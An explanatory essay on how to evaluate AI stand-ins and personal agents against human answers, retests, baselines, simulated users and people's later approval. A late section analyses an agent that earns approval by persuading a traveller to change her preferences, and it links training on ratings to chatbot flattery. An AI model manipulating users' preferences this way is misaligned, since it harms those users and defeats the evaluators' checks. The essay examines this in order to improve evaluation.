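Some methods can predict how an individual annotator will vote from as few as ten of her past answers. Some researchers collect far more data from each person, such as a two-hour interview or answers to hundreds of questions, to build an *AI stand-in*, a system meant to answer or decide as that person would. Many papers call these systems *digital twins*. An agent that shops or books travel for someone does part of the same job, because it must guess what she would pick from options she hasn't seen.

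To test a stand-in, a researcher hides some of the person's answers from it, asks it the same questions, and counts the matches. Interpreting the count is harder than obtaining it, because the same stand-in can look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on what its count is compared with.

### Two hours of interview and a retest

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tested AI stand-ins for 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life, including their childhood, work, health, money, politics and religion. Participants then filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked Americans' attitudes and circumstances since 1972. About two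 weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which let the researchers measure each person's retest agreement, or how closely their two sets of responses matched.

The study first appeared in 2024, with stand-ins that ran on GPT-4o. The current version, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5. The model receives some information about a participant and is told to imitate them, but it never sees the answers it has to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

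| Source of the answers | Match with participants | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 74.6% | 0% |
| Stand-in, demographics only | 60.4% | 76.0% | 5% |
| Stand-in, interview | 69.4% | 87.3% | 50% |
| Stand-in, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 91.6% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 94.6% | 79% |
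| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The match rates come from the study, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers trained further on other participants' answers to the same 150 questions. An agent facing a new question usually has no such answers to learn from. The extra training also did little without personal information, since a version given only demographics reached 62.2%.

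### Two readings of 72.8%

A stand-in's *normalised accuracy* is its accuracy divided by retest agreement. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a value of 1.0 means that the stand-in matches the person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later. This adjustment is fair because a stand-in should not be penalised for failing to predict an answer that the participant would have changed anyway.

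The low end of the scale is a problem because a stand-in that knows nothing about the person still scores well above zero. Random guessing matched 35% of answers, which becomes 44% after the division. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question scores 74.6%.

The other reading starts from the commonest answer instead of from zero:

share of the gap = (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 ≈ 67%

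So the stand-in with the interview and the survey answers closes about two-thirds of the gap between a guess that ignores the person and the person's own answers two weeks later. This share is the better figure for an evaluator who wants to know how much an agent has learned about its user. It also separates the stand-ins more clearly. The one with only demographics is behind by 16 points on normalised accuracy and by 62 points on the share of the gap closed.

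The gap measure is unstable when the gap is small. If 90% of people give the same answer to a question and retest agreement is 92%, one extra match in a hundred moves the score by 50 points. The score also depends on the source of the most common answers. The 59.3% starting point uses the participants' own answers, which the stand-ins never saw. When Park and colleagues instead used the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS, these matched 56.3% on the 132 questions that allowed the comparison. A lower starting point makes the stand-ins look somewhat better.

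A score of 100% on either measure doesn't mean a model is perfect, because a model can match people's original answers more often than they do themselves on a retest. On the 18 questions with unordered answers, the fine-tuned model matched 85.7% and the participants matched themselves on 86.0%, so its normalised accuracy is 99.7%, but it could still improve. On the 52 yes/no questions, the participants' agreement was 88.4%, which would put the best possible score at about 93.8% if slips were equally likely on every question. The model scored 86.1%, well below that.

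#### The 85% headline

In 2024, the study's headline result was that stand-ins built from interviews predicted people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when retested. The current version still includes results for GPT-4o, and now gives the interview stand-ins a raw accuracy of 65.6% and a normalised accuracy of 0.83. They score 6.3/20.2, or about 31%, on the gap measure. The stand-ins that used only demographics had a normalised accuracy of 0.71 and a raw accuracy of 56.2%, three points lower than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

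A reader who saw the score go from 85% in 2024 to 92% in 2026 might think that there was little left to gain at first, and that a newer model and more data had gained about half of it. The gap measure rises from 31% to 67% over the same period. Raw accuracy now comes first, with retest agreement beside it, which is a clear improvement. The ratio has moved to an appendix.

Dividing accuracy by retest agreement can also hide which groups get less accurate stand-ins. Participants with household incomes under $10,000 were among the hardest to predict and changed their own answers most. The stand-ins' accuracy differed by 2.6 points between the best and worst income groups, and the participants' retest agreement differed by 3.9 points. Dividing each group's accuracy by its own retest agreement removes or even reverses the accuracy gap, but an agent would still choose wrongly more often for the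 poorer group.

#### Opinions and facts

The GSS covers people's circumstances as well as their views, so the 72.8% score reflects both. In one of the study's examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and so no workplace supervisor, and answer a question about supervisors correctly. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't show what the participant wants. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one in ten scored questions and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

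Adding the survey answers to the interview improved accuracy in every section of the GSS, so the gains weren't limited to factual questions. Evaluators of personal agents would still benefit from scoring the attitude questions separately.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. By the recruitment firm's count, only 72% of the people who finished the first round completed the second, and those who return probably answer more consistently than those who don't. The original preregistration didn't include the combined stand-ins or the fine-tuned model. Three of the authors cofounded Simile, which builds AI simulations of people, and two more have a stake in Simile or a similar company. The authors collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterward.

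### Stand-ins that hardly ever change their minds

A match rate treats "agree" instead of "strongly agree" as a plain miss. For questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues therefore also report a *latent correlation*, which treats each answer as a rough mark on a continuous scale and estimates how closely the underlying positions agree. The stand-ins with interviews and surveys correlated with participants at 0.64. Participants correlated with their own retest at 0.76, and the stand-ins with a second run of themselves at 0.98. Spearman's formula corrects for noise on both sides:

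0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) ≈ 0.74

The right comparison for the corrected 0.74 is 1, which a stand-in would reach if it tracked everyone's steady position exactly. Squaring 0.74 suggests that the stand-ins account for about 55% of the variation in those positions. The participants' 0.76 still contains the noise in people's answers, which the correction removed from the 0.74, so the closeness of the two figures doesn't show that the stand-ins are almost as good as the people. The right comparison for the uncorrected 0.64 is √0.76, or 0.87, the most that a noiseless stand-in could achieve against noisy answers.

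Almost all of the correction comes from the participants' inconsistency, because the stand-ins answer so consistently. The researchers ran the stand-ins for 200 people twice. On the GSS, stand-ins given only the interview repeated 96% of their answers and those given interviews and surveys repeated 95%, while the people themselves repeated 80%. In the economic games, the stand-ins made the same choice 87% to 89% of the time and the people did so 53% of the time.

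Always giving someone's usual answer can be an advantage for an agent acting for one person, because it matches them more often than copying their wavering would. It is a problem for a researcher studying a group. If 1,000 travellers each take the short layover 60% of the time, about 600 of them will take it on any given trip, but all 1,000 stand-ins will choose it. The study found some of this loss of variation. Answers from stand-ins that used interviews and surveys varied 87% as much as people's answers, and answers from stand-ins that used only demographics varied 70% as much.

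The repetition also makes a stand-in useless for finding out how firm someone's views are. If a researcher retested stand-ins instead of people, nearly everyone would seem to have settled opinions, and the retest would not detect Converse's non-attitudes.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the personal information made a difference by running the model with the same prompt but no information about the person, which produced a generic respondent. The demographic stand-ins agreed with the generic respondent on 75% of answers and with the participant on only 61%. The stand-ins given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic respondent on 64% and with the participant on 73%. When one of these better-informed stand-ins differed from the generic respondent, its answer matched the participant's 67% of the time, while the generic answer would have matched at most 25% of the time. Their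 answers therefore reflected information about the individual as well as the model's defaults.

### Choices with money at stake

The economic games are the part of the study most like an agent handling someone's money, and richer information didn't help there. Participants decided, for example, how much of a sum to give to a stranger, how much to send to a partner who might return some of it, and how much to pay into a common pot. The researchers put each choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the stand-in's choice and the participant's, so a lower number means a closer match.

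| Source of the choices | Average distance from participants' choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Stand-in, interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The group's average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Stand-in, demographics only | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics only | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 0.24 |
| The participants two weeks later | 0.21 |

The fine-tuned model given only demographics produced the same set of choices for every participant, yet it beat every stand-in meant to imitate a particular person. It could also beat the group's average, because the middle choice, not the average, minimises this kind of error. The fine-tuned model given the interviews did slightly better, but it too gave nearly everyone the same answers. An evaluator who saw only 0.24 next to the retest figure of 0.21 would think the model had captured these people's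 individual preferences well.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. The study's main correlation for the games compares one person's five choices with the stand-in's five. Most people give a stranger less than they send to a partner who may pay them back, so a stand-in that reproduces only this pattern will correlate fairly well with almost anybody. By that measure, the best-informed stand-ins scored 0.45. An appendix instead reports how well the stand-ins predict who gives more and who gives less within each game. That correlation is 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own retest. Personality scores show the same pattern, with the interview stand-ins correlating at 0.83 with each person's profile of five traits, but at only 0.56 on average when ranking people on a single trait.

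The researchers attribute the weak results in the games to *hyper-rationality*, a tendency for stand-ins to behave more like calculating money-makers than people do, but this doesn't fit the trust game. In that game, the experimenters tripled whatever a player sent, and partners returned 47% of the tripled amount on average, or $1.41 for each dollar sent. A player who cared only about money should therefore have sent everything. Participants sent 68%, while the best-informed stand-ins sent only 52%, close to the generic respondent's 50%. The stand-ins seem more likely to have stayed near the model's default because the interviews contained little that would move them away from it.

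*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) also suggests that relevance matters more than volume. The researchers varied the information a model was given about a person before it predicted their personality answers. A selection closely related to personality worked nearly as well as everything the researchers had. Two hours of questions about someone's childhood, rent and religion may reveal little about what they will do with a stranger's money. An agent that books travel might likewise get more use from ten of a person's old bookings than from two hours of such questions.

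### The same people on unfamiliar questions

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a larger dataset for building stand-ins, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), its stand-ins matched 71.7% of the answers they had to predict, or about 87.7% of retest agreement. These figures are close to Park and colleagues' results for interviews alone.

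Stand-ins do worse on new material. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested stand-ins built from the same panel on a large set of new studies (19, according to Park and colleagues). Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with people's, and they were only modestly more accurate than the underlying model without any personal information. Noise in people's answers can't explain a correlation that low. If retest reliability were 0.64, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to 0.25.

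AI stand-ins can match people's answers more than 70% of the time even when the correlation between the two sets of answers is only 0.20. Suppose 80% of people pick A and 20% pick B, and the stand-ins also pick A for 80% of people. If the stand-ins' answers were assigned at random, they would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. With a correlation of 0.20, they match 74.4% of the time, which is still less than the 80% they would match by always answering A. The match rate mostly reflects how lopsided the question is. The low correlation shows that the stand-ins are poor at identifying which people pick B.

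Zhang and Ma found this combination when they ran several newer models on the *Twin-2K-500* data. Average accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model, but most correlations on single questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than a random baseline. The stand-ins' predictions were also too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. Some of this error is unavoidable because any good forecast leaves out the random part of a person's answer, but it means that people with extreme preferences get the least faithful stand-ins.

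The models also failed to reproduce many human biases. Of the 16 well-known effects that appeared in the human sample, the models reproduced between five and 11. When people estimate the number of countries in Africa, an irrelevant number shown beforehand usually pulls their guesses towards it. One model's stand-ins gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. An agent that gets a fact right when its user would have got it wrong is probably helping her.

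In the vaccine question, where vaccinating could itself cause harm, about 45% of people typically refuse. Among the stand-ins for which the paper gives figures, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Psychologists call people's reluctance *omission bias*, but some of those who refuse would defend their choice on reflection. The answer key therefore can't show whether a stand-in that accepts on their behalf has corrected a mistake or overruled a preference.

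Stand-ins may also miss changes over time. Zhang and Ma used survey data from different points in the COVID-19 pandemic and told the models the date and what was happening. The models usually recognised this information, but adding it barely changed their accuracy. A stand-in built from an interview last year may keep answering as the person would have then, even when told what has happened since.

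*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* notes that predicting held-out answers doesn't show how many real people a researcher can do without. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, tried to measure this by combining AI answers with answers from a sample of real people and calculating how much weight to give the AI answers when estimating the average response to each question. Average agreement between the AI and people was fairly high on the 68 *Twin-2K-500* questions, but the best weight was zero for 26 of them. AI answers help in this method only if they vary with people's answers, so a stand-in that answers A for everyone adds nothing, however often A is right. Their approach needed about 11% fewer human answers, and most of that reduction came from asking more people the questions that the AI predicted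 badly.

### Relatives choosing for patients

Doctors have long relied on human stand-ins. When a patient is too ill to speak, they often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test relatives the same way they test AI stand-ins. They ask patients what treatment they would want in various imagined conditions, and ask the relatives to predict the answers.

In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. The representatives predicted 68% of the patients' choices correctly. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked them for the role, or when the two had talked about treatment beforehand.

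Patients' own choices also change over time. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found 24 studies that reported how many end-of-life preferences stayed the same, and in 17 of them more than 70% did. Choices to refuse treatment tended to be more stable than choices to receive it.

Dividing the relatives' 68% accuracy by the rate at which patients repeat their own choices would make the relatives look much better. If patients repeat 80% of their choices, the relatives' normalised score is 85%, the same as the headline score for AI in 2024. If patients repeat only 70%, the relatives score 97%, though few people would describe a spouse who gets one life-or-death choice in three wrong as 97% accurate. These scores are only illustrative, because the accuracy and stability figures come from different patients.

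Predicting the most common answer is a strong baseline here as well. In a 2002 study of elderly outpatients, Renate Houts and colleagues found that predicting the choice most patients made was about as accurate as asking a relative. If a hospital cared only about match rates, it could use a table of common preferences instead of asking the family.

Many patients would object, both because the table is impersonal and because they want doctors and relatives to have some discretion. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly doctors and relatives should follow their written wishes if the patients later became unable to decide. While 39% wanted no departure from those wishes, 31% would have given doctors and relatives complete freedom to override them. If the daughter of a patient in the second group chose differently for good reasons, she would be doing what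 the patient wanted, but a fidelity score would count her choice as an error.

Strangers can also predict people reasonably well from what they have written. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked human judges and AI models to pick a person's real reply from four options after seeing that person's earlier messages or background. On the questions both attempted, the human judges' majority vote was right 66.0% of the time and GPT-5 was right 60.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Another model did better than GPT-5 on the full test, and newer ones may have closed the gap. The human figure is still useful because it shows how well attentive readers can do with the same information.

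### Writing the preferences in advance

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by inventing a user. They write down the user's preferences, have a language model play the user in conversation, and test whether the agent discovers those preferences and acts on them. CoShop, from the paper *Beyond Expert Users*, and APOLLO are benchmarks of this type. Because the evaluators wrote the preferences themselves, they have an exact standard to measure the agent against.

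The traveller flying from Melbourne to Washington can serve as such a user. Her card might state that she wants to minimise

total cost = price + $25 × hours of layover

The agent doesn't see the card. The ticket with the nineteen-hour stop costs $1,400, or $1,875 if each hour of layover is counted at her rate of $25. The ticket with the three-hour stop costs $1,520, or $1,595 counted the same way. An agent that books the first ticket therefore leaves her $280 worse off by her own measure. The evaluator can also see why the agent went wrong. If it never asked about layovers, it failed to find the preference. If it asked, heard the answer and still bought the cheaper ticket, it failed to use what it knew. No study of real people can separate these failures so cleanly, because nobody can look up exactly how much a real traveller would pay to avoid an hour of layover.

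These tests can show that an agent is incompetent, since one that can't satisfy a simulated user with three fixed wishes and perfect recall of them will hardly do better with a real person. Passing them is much weaker evidence that an agent will serve real people well. The simulated traveller puts the same price on an hour of layover whatever the web page or time of day. An agent can do very well by asking "How much would you pay to avoid an hour's layover?", because the model playing her can look up the answer in its profile. A real traveller might picture a coffee and a newspaper and say $5, and an agent that relied on this question would buy the wrong ticket.

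An evaluator could write cards with unformed or inconsistent preferences. A card might describe a traveler who hasn't thought about layovers and will form a view from whatever the agent shows her, or one who picks the cheaper ticket when prices are in large type and the shorter trip when travel times are. This would test whether an agent can cope with such preferences, but the benchmark would lose its exact answer key, because the evaluator would have to decide which ticket is right for someone whose choice depends on how the options are presented.

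The model playing the user can also spoil the test. It may reveal every wish in the first message, forget one halfway through, or politely accept a bad result. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked whether existing ways of grading simulated users would detect such faults. They took records of real people working with agents on web apps, documents and the like, built a simulated version of each user, and deliberately introduced ten faults, such as replacing the user's goal, removing the user's constraints, making the user approve broken work, or telling the user to favour one agent.

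Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work. A simulated traveller with this fault will thank the agent for the nineteen-hour stop, and a benchmark that relies on her approval will record a success.

Zhou and colleagues then designed their own measures, which caught all ten planted faults. They had already seen what the older measures missed, so this result doesn't show how well the new ones would catch faults that weren't planted. In their tests on 351 real sessions, simulated users could resemble real ones as a group, with similar patterns of requests and complaints, while an individual simulated user pursued the wrong goal or ignored a constraint. The simulator that best reproduced the reference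 ranking of agents also wasn't the one that best resembled the users.

### Simulated users who are too alike

A benchmark with 1,000 simulated users may contain far fewer than 1,000 kinds of user. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* measured this with the reviews of about 268,000 Amazon customers. The researchers placed real and simulated customers on a map where those with similar preferences sit close together. Basing a simulated customer on a real one's history worked much better than letting the model invent one. Even so, only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real customers had a simulated customer nearby.

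On a similarity scale where 1 means identical preferences, simulated customers in the same group scored 0.94 to 0.99 with one another, while matched real customers scored 0.56 to 0.68. Yet the simulated customers ranked individual products correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Most people prefer a well-made kettle to a poorly made one, so a simulated customer can get most comparisons right without reproducing any of the tastes that distinguish one buyer from another.

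Simulated users resemble real people more closely when they are based on better descriptions. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that when a description leaves something out, the model fills the gap with generic behaviour. They had a model describe a real user from a conversation, then used the description to simulate the conversation again. Comparing the two versions showed what the description had missed, so the model could rewrite it. The average similarity score rose from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10 after one round, and to 6.10 after ten. A small model trained on these corrections wrote more useful descriptions than GPT-5.5 did, and the users simulated from them differed more from one another.

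In the main tests, a single model, GPT-5.4 mini, played the user, played the assistant and gave the scores, so some of the improvement could be limited to features that model detects. The researchers did check its judgements against people's. The method also copies how users behave in conversation, such as how they phrase requests and respond to mistakes. A simulated traveller could match the real one's impatience and spelling but have different preferences.

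The similarity among simulated travellers matters most for people with unusual preferences. Suppose 5% of real travellers would happily take an overnight stop to save $120, but every simulated traveller values an hour at between $20 and $30. An agent that always books the shorter trip will score 100% with the simulated travellers, however many the evaluator adds, but it will choose wrongly every time for the 5% who would rather save the money.

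## Letting people judge the agent afterwards

Unlike a simulated traveller, a real one has to sit through any layover the agent books. An evaluator can therefore wait until the agent has booked something and then ask her whether she accepts it.

There is a good case for using her answer as the reference. She left the layover out of her instruction because it didn't occur to her, and nobody could foresee every odd itinerary an agent might find. Afterwards she has a single itinerary to judge, and she knows its times, price and cancellation terms. She also still decides what counts as faithful. If she is one of the few people who would happily sleep in an airport to save $120, she can say so, and the evaluator has no reason to mark the booking wrong because most travellers would hate it.

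Researchers who score agents in other ways often still defer to people's own judgment of the agent. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to represent people in group discussions and used other models to score them, but concede in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that the fidelity of a representative is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement".

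But her approval is only as reliable as the information she has. She gave the booking five stars before she read the itinerary, so an evaluator who wants the benefit of hindsight has to make sure she has the relevant facts before she rates the agent.

### Approval, correction and trust

Approving of an outcome, correcting an action and trusting an agent are different judgments, but evaluators often use one to measure the others. Suppose the agent books the three-hour stop, a storm closes the airport, and the traveller has to spend the night there anyway. She is unhappy with the trip, but she wouldn't change the booking and would let the agent book again. Suppose instead that it books the nineteen-hour stop and the airline unexpectedly gives her a hotel room. She enjoys the trip, but tells the agent never to take that risk again. The second booking would get the higher satisfaction score,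 even though she endorses only the first.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, distinguishes feedback on a piece of work, on the procedure behind it, and on the agent's beliefs about the person. The traveller might correct a misspelt name on her ticket, the agent's habit of booking before checking the baggage fees, or its belief that she would give up a night's sleep for $120. Only the last correction shows that the agent has misjudged what she wants. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with a person's decisions separately from the quality of the work.

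People can distrust an agent for reasons other than its errors. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, consider agents that answer for an absent colleague. If a reply seems wrong, the agent may have a poor profile of the colleague, the language model may have made something up, or the reader may not know what the colleague thinks. The reader can't tell which from the reply alone. This argument comes from design discussions, not an experiment, but it explains why a low trust rating is a poor measure of error. A link to a memo in which the colleague took the same position would give the reader something to check.

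### Twelve people and their energy agents

High trust can also mislead. Fell studied *co-design*, in which people help build the agents that will represent them. Twelve people in the UK each filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and finances, and GPT-5 turned their answers into a written description. In an online interview of up to an hour, they corrected the description, gave their views on a few energy proposals, and then saw the agent's views on the same proposals. Where the agent's views differed badly from the participant's, Fell used the participant's comments to revise the description and, if time allowed, ran the agent again. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

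Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their final agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But on the new scenarios, some agents took the same side as their owners every time and others almost never did. Unlike the participants, the agents never chose "neither support nor oppose", and they were more likely to express strong support or opposition.

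One scenario proposed slowing the charging of electric cars when wind and solar power ran low. Whenever a participant and an agent disagreed, the agent was in favour and the participant was against. Participants worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents' answers focused on the benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents had no specific information about participants' views on it. Agents did best on questions where participants mostly agreed with one another, which are the questions where an agent needs to know least about its owner. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

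Fell calls co-design an "overtrust engine" and suggests several ways it could lead people to trust an agent too much. Participants saw only a few tests, and most ended well because participants could fix the failures. People tend to like things they helped to make, and they readily accept general descriptions as personal ones (the *Barnum effect*). Some may also have liked how the agent made them sound. One participant supported making discounted energy for poorer households conditional on prices that varied with the time of day, partly because this might discourage people from sitting and watching television. The agent stressed how hard it would be for those households to change their habits. The participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

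The study can't show that taking part raised anyone's trust, because all 12 people took part, leaving no comparison group. Almost all of them had liked the first description, which GPT-5 wrote before the interview. They rated their agents without seeing the answers to the new scenarios, so their ratings may have been a fair summary of what they had seen.

The measure of accuracy is uncertain too. One participant opposed discounted tariffs in the interview but was neutral about a similar proposal in the later survey. The agent gave the earlier view, which counted as a mismatch. Fell accepts that the survey isn't a stable ground truth, since people had few settled opinions on these topics. But that wouldn't explain why the agents were never neutral, or why their errors about car charging were all in the same direction.

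A larger study could give half the participants an agent built with their help and the other half an agent built from the survey alone. If co-design causes overtrust, ratings in the first group should rise more than accuracy does. The researchers could also include some answers from a stranger's agent without telling participants. People often fail to notice when someone swaps their answers. If participants approved of the stranger's agent as often as their own, their approval would be poor evidence that an agent represented them in particular.

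### Eight users who made a correction

Corrections seem harder to fake than ratings, because a person has to find something wrong and change it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents take part in discussions for people who aren't there. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and joins discussions when it judges that it has enough information about the user's views. It then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks statements that the whole group might adopt. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has contributed, and a weekly email shows them one action that a language model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them.

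Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had ever revised one. This would reflect very well on the agents if everyone who left their opinions unrevised approved of them, but some may not have.

Other results from the site make that doubtful. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 of the opinions compared were based on interviews, and similar opinions can all be right, but some of these users probably had something to correct.

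Few corrections may simply mean few checks:

correction rate = share of actions that are wrong × share the user checks × share of the errors she sees that she fixes

Suppose a user corrects two of her agent's 200 actions, or 1%. If she checks everything and fixes every error, 1% of the actions were wrong. If she opens one action in ten and fixes half of the errors she sees, 20% of the actions were wrong (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01). An evaluator can't distinguish these cases without a record of what she opened. Even with that record, the actions in the weekly email are a biased sample, because a model chose them for looking risky. Asking users about a few actions picked at random would give a less biased sample.

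The corrections people do make can be ambiguous. Low and colleagues point out that the site doesn't record whether a user is fixing the agent's mistake or has changed their mind, perhaps after reading what the group concluded. They suggest asking the user. A correction also affects only what the agent does next, so the user has to find and edit each of its earlier contributions to similar discussions. There are more of these to find when the agent has been more active.

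### The same outcome for the group

Users of Habermolt judge what an agent said in their name, while Jarrett and colleagues would judge the agent by the outcome for the group. By their standard, an agent represents a person well if the outcome is worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached if that person had been there.

They give two reasons for not requiring an exact copy of the person's behaviour. Copying every phrase is stricter than necessary, since many differences in wording have no effect on the result. But matching the person closely at each step may not be strict enough, because small differences can build up over several rounds. Their measure therefore compares expected payoffs at the end, and takes the worst case over a range of decision procedures:

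representation gap = largest difference, over all procedures considered, between the payoffs with the person and the payoffs with the agent

They tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions of political questions in the UK. In each discussion, three to five people had written opinions, an AI mediator had drafted a joint statement, the people had criticised it, and the mediator had revised it. They replaced only the criticisms with ones written by language models and had the mediator revise the draft again. Another model estimated how much each replaced participant would agree with the new statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when the criticisms came from models trained on such discussions, but fell significantly when they came from models without that training.

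An AI judge compared the new statements with the originals and found less difference when a model replaced only one person than when it replaced everybody. The weakest untrained model fell 13% short of the best possible result in the first case and 30% short in the second. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that stand out from the rest.

That tendency exposes a weakness in judging by outcomes. One participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the issue well. If the mediator would have ignored the warning, the group gets the same statement and the agent passes, even though it left out the one thing the participant wanted to say. The worst-case rule gives some protection, because a range of procedures could include one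 in which the warning would affect the statement, but the experiment used a single mediator. People may also want the group to hear their objection even when they expect to lose.

The experiment predicted people's approval of the new statements, but no participant judged them. The researchers leave human validation to future work, and they intend the agents to simulate discussions, not to replace people in real ones.

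### When the agent changes the person who judges it

The most serious objection to relying on later approval is that an agent can earn it by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of evaluating events can change over time, partly because of what the agent does. When the plan she judges best changes as a result, someone has to decide whether the agent should serve her earlier or later evaluation.

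Suppose an agent will book two trips for the traveller, a few months apart. It can book short stops both times, as she would herself. Or it can book long stops and keep sending her cheerful messages about airport lounges and the money she is saving, so that she likes long stops by the second trip. She initially values each short stop at 2 and each long stop at −3. Once the messages have persuaded her, she values each long stop at 8. If the agent doesn't persuade her, her preferences don't change.

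| Whose view counts | Short stops, no persuasion | Long stops, with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self judges both trips | 2 + 2 = 4 | −3 − 3 = −6 |
| She judges each trip at the time | 2 + 2 = 4 | −3 + 8 = 5 |
| Her later self judges both trips | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Later approval corresponds to the bottom row, where persuasion wins easily. If developers train the agent to maximise approval at the end, training will favour whatever produces approval, even if the agent has no wish to manipulate her. Changing her tastes may be easier than finding cheap tickets with short stops. Carroll and colleagues think the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this row, since people rate a reply after reading it. That could help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

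Asking her at the time of each trip weakens the incentive to persuade her but doesn't remove it. Persuading her still scores higher, by 5 to 4, because it gains more on the second trip than it loses on the first, and its lead would grow with every further trip.

An evaluator could rely on the earlier self instead. That works in the table, but it assumes that the earlier self is worth protecting. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wants to see no conspiracy theories unless he already believes in them, in which case he wants to see them all the time. An agent that serves the Bob it first meets will show him none if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep drawing him back to them even after he begins to doubt them. Serving an early wish can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would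 hate being one.

Another option is to count both selves. The agent may then act only if every self the person could become would be at least as well off, by its own standards, as if the agent had done nothing. In the table, with the short stops as the "do nothing" plan, this rules out persuasion because the earlier self rates the short stops at 4 and persuasion at −6. But when the selves disagree sharply, doing nothing may be the only plan allowed. An AI tutor could fail this test because its pupil starts out hating algebra.

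The paper compares eight rules. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the agent, which gives up any improvement the agent could bring about. Another treats a single set of preferences as correct, which requires someone to choose that set. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule they examined either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

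We can't tell from the numbers which kinds of influence are acceptable. Suppose the table described morning runs instead of long stops, and an agent had kept persuading the traveller to go running until she loved it. Every figure could stay the same, but many people would now agree with her later self.

An evaluator can record what a person wants before the agent acts, ask again afterwards, and report both answers. If the person approves only afterwards, the evaluator should find out how her view changed, and whether the agent gave her accurate information or just kept sending cheerful messages. A comparison group without the agent would show how much people's views change anyway.

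Fell's interviews used part of this design, because participants gave their own view before they saw the agent's. One participant had opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by somebody else. This looks more like clarification than manipulation. But a score based only on final agreement would count the agent as right from the start, even though the participant had changed their view.

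### Acting or asking

How much freedom an agent gets can depend on which reference it is measured against. Suppose the traveller loses 1 unit of value by answering a question from her agent and 8 if the agent does the wrong thing. The agent is 95% faithful by one reference and 80% by another.

expected loss from acting = (1 − fidelity) × 8

The agent should act under the more favourable reference, because the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is less than the loss from asking a question. It should ask under the other reference, where the expected loss from acting is 0.20 × 8 = 1.6. The break-even point is 87.5%.

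If she isn't sure which reference reflects what she wants, she can weight the two losses by how likely each reference is to be right. Acting then has the lower expected loss only if she thinks the reference that favours it is more likely than not to be right. This works only when there is a fact about her preferences to be unsure of, so it doesn't help when the two references belong to her and her brother, who want different things.

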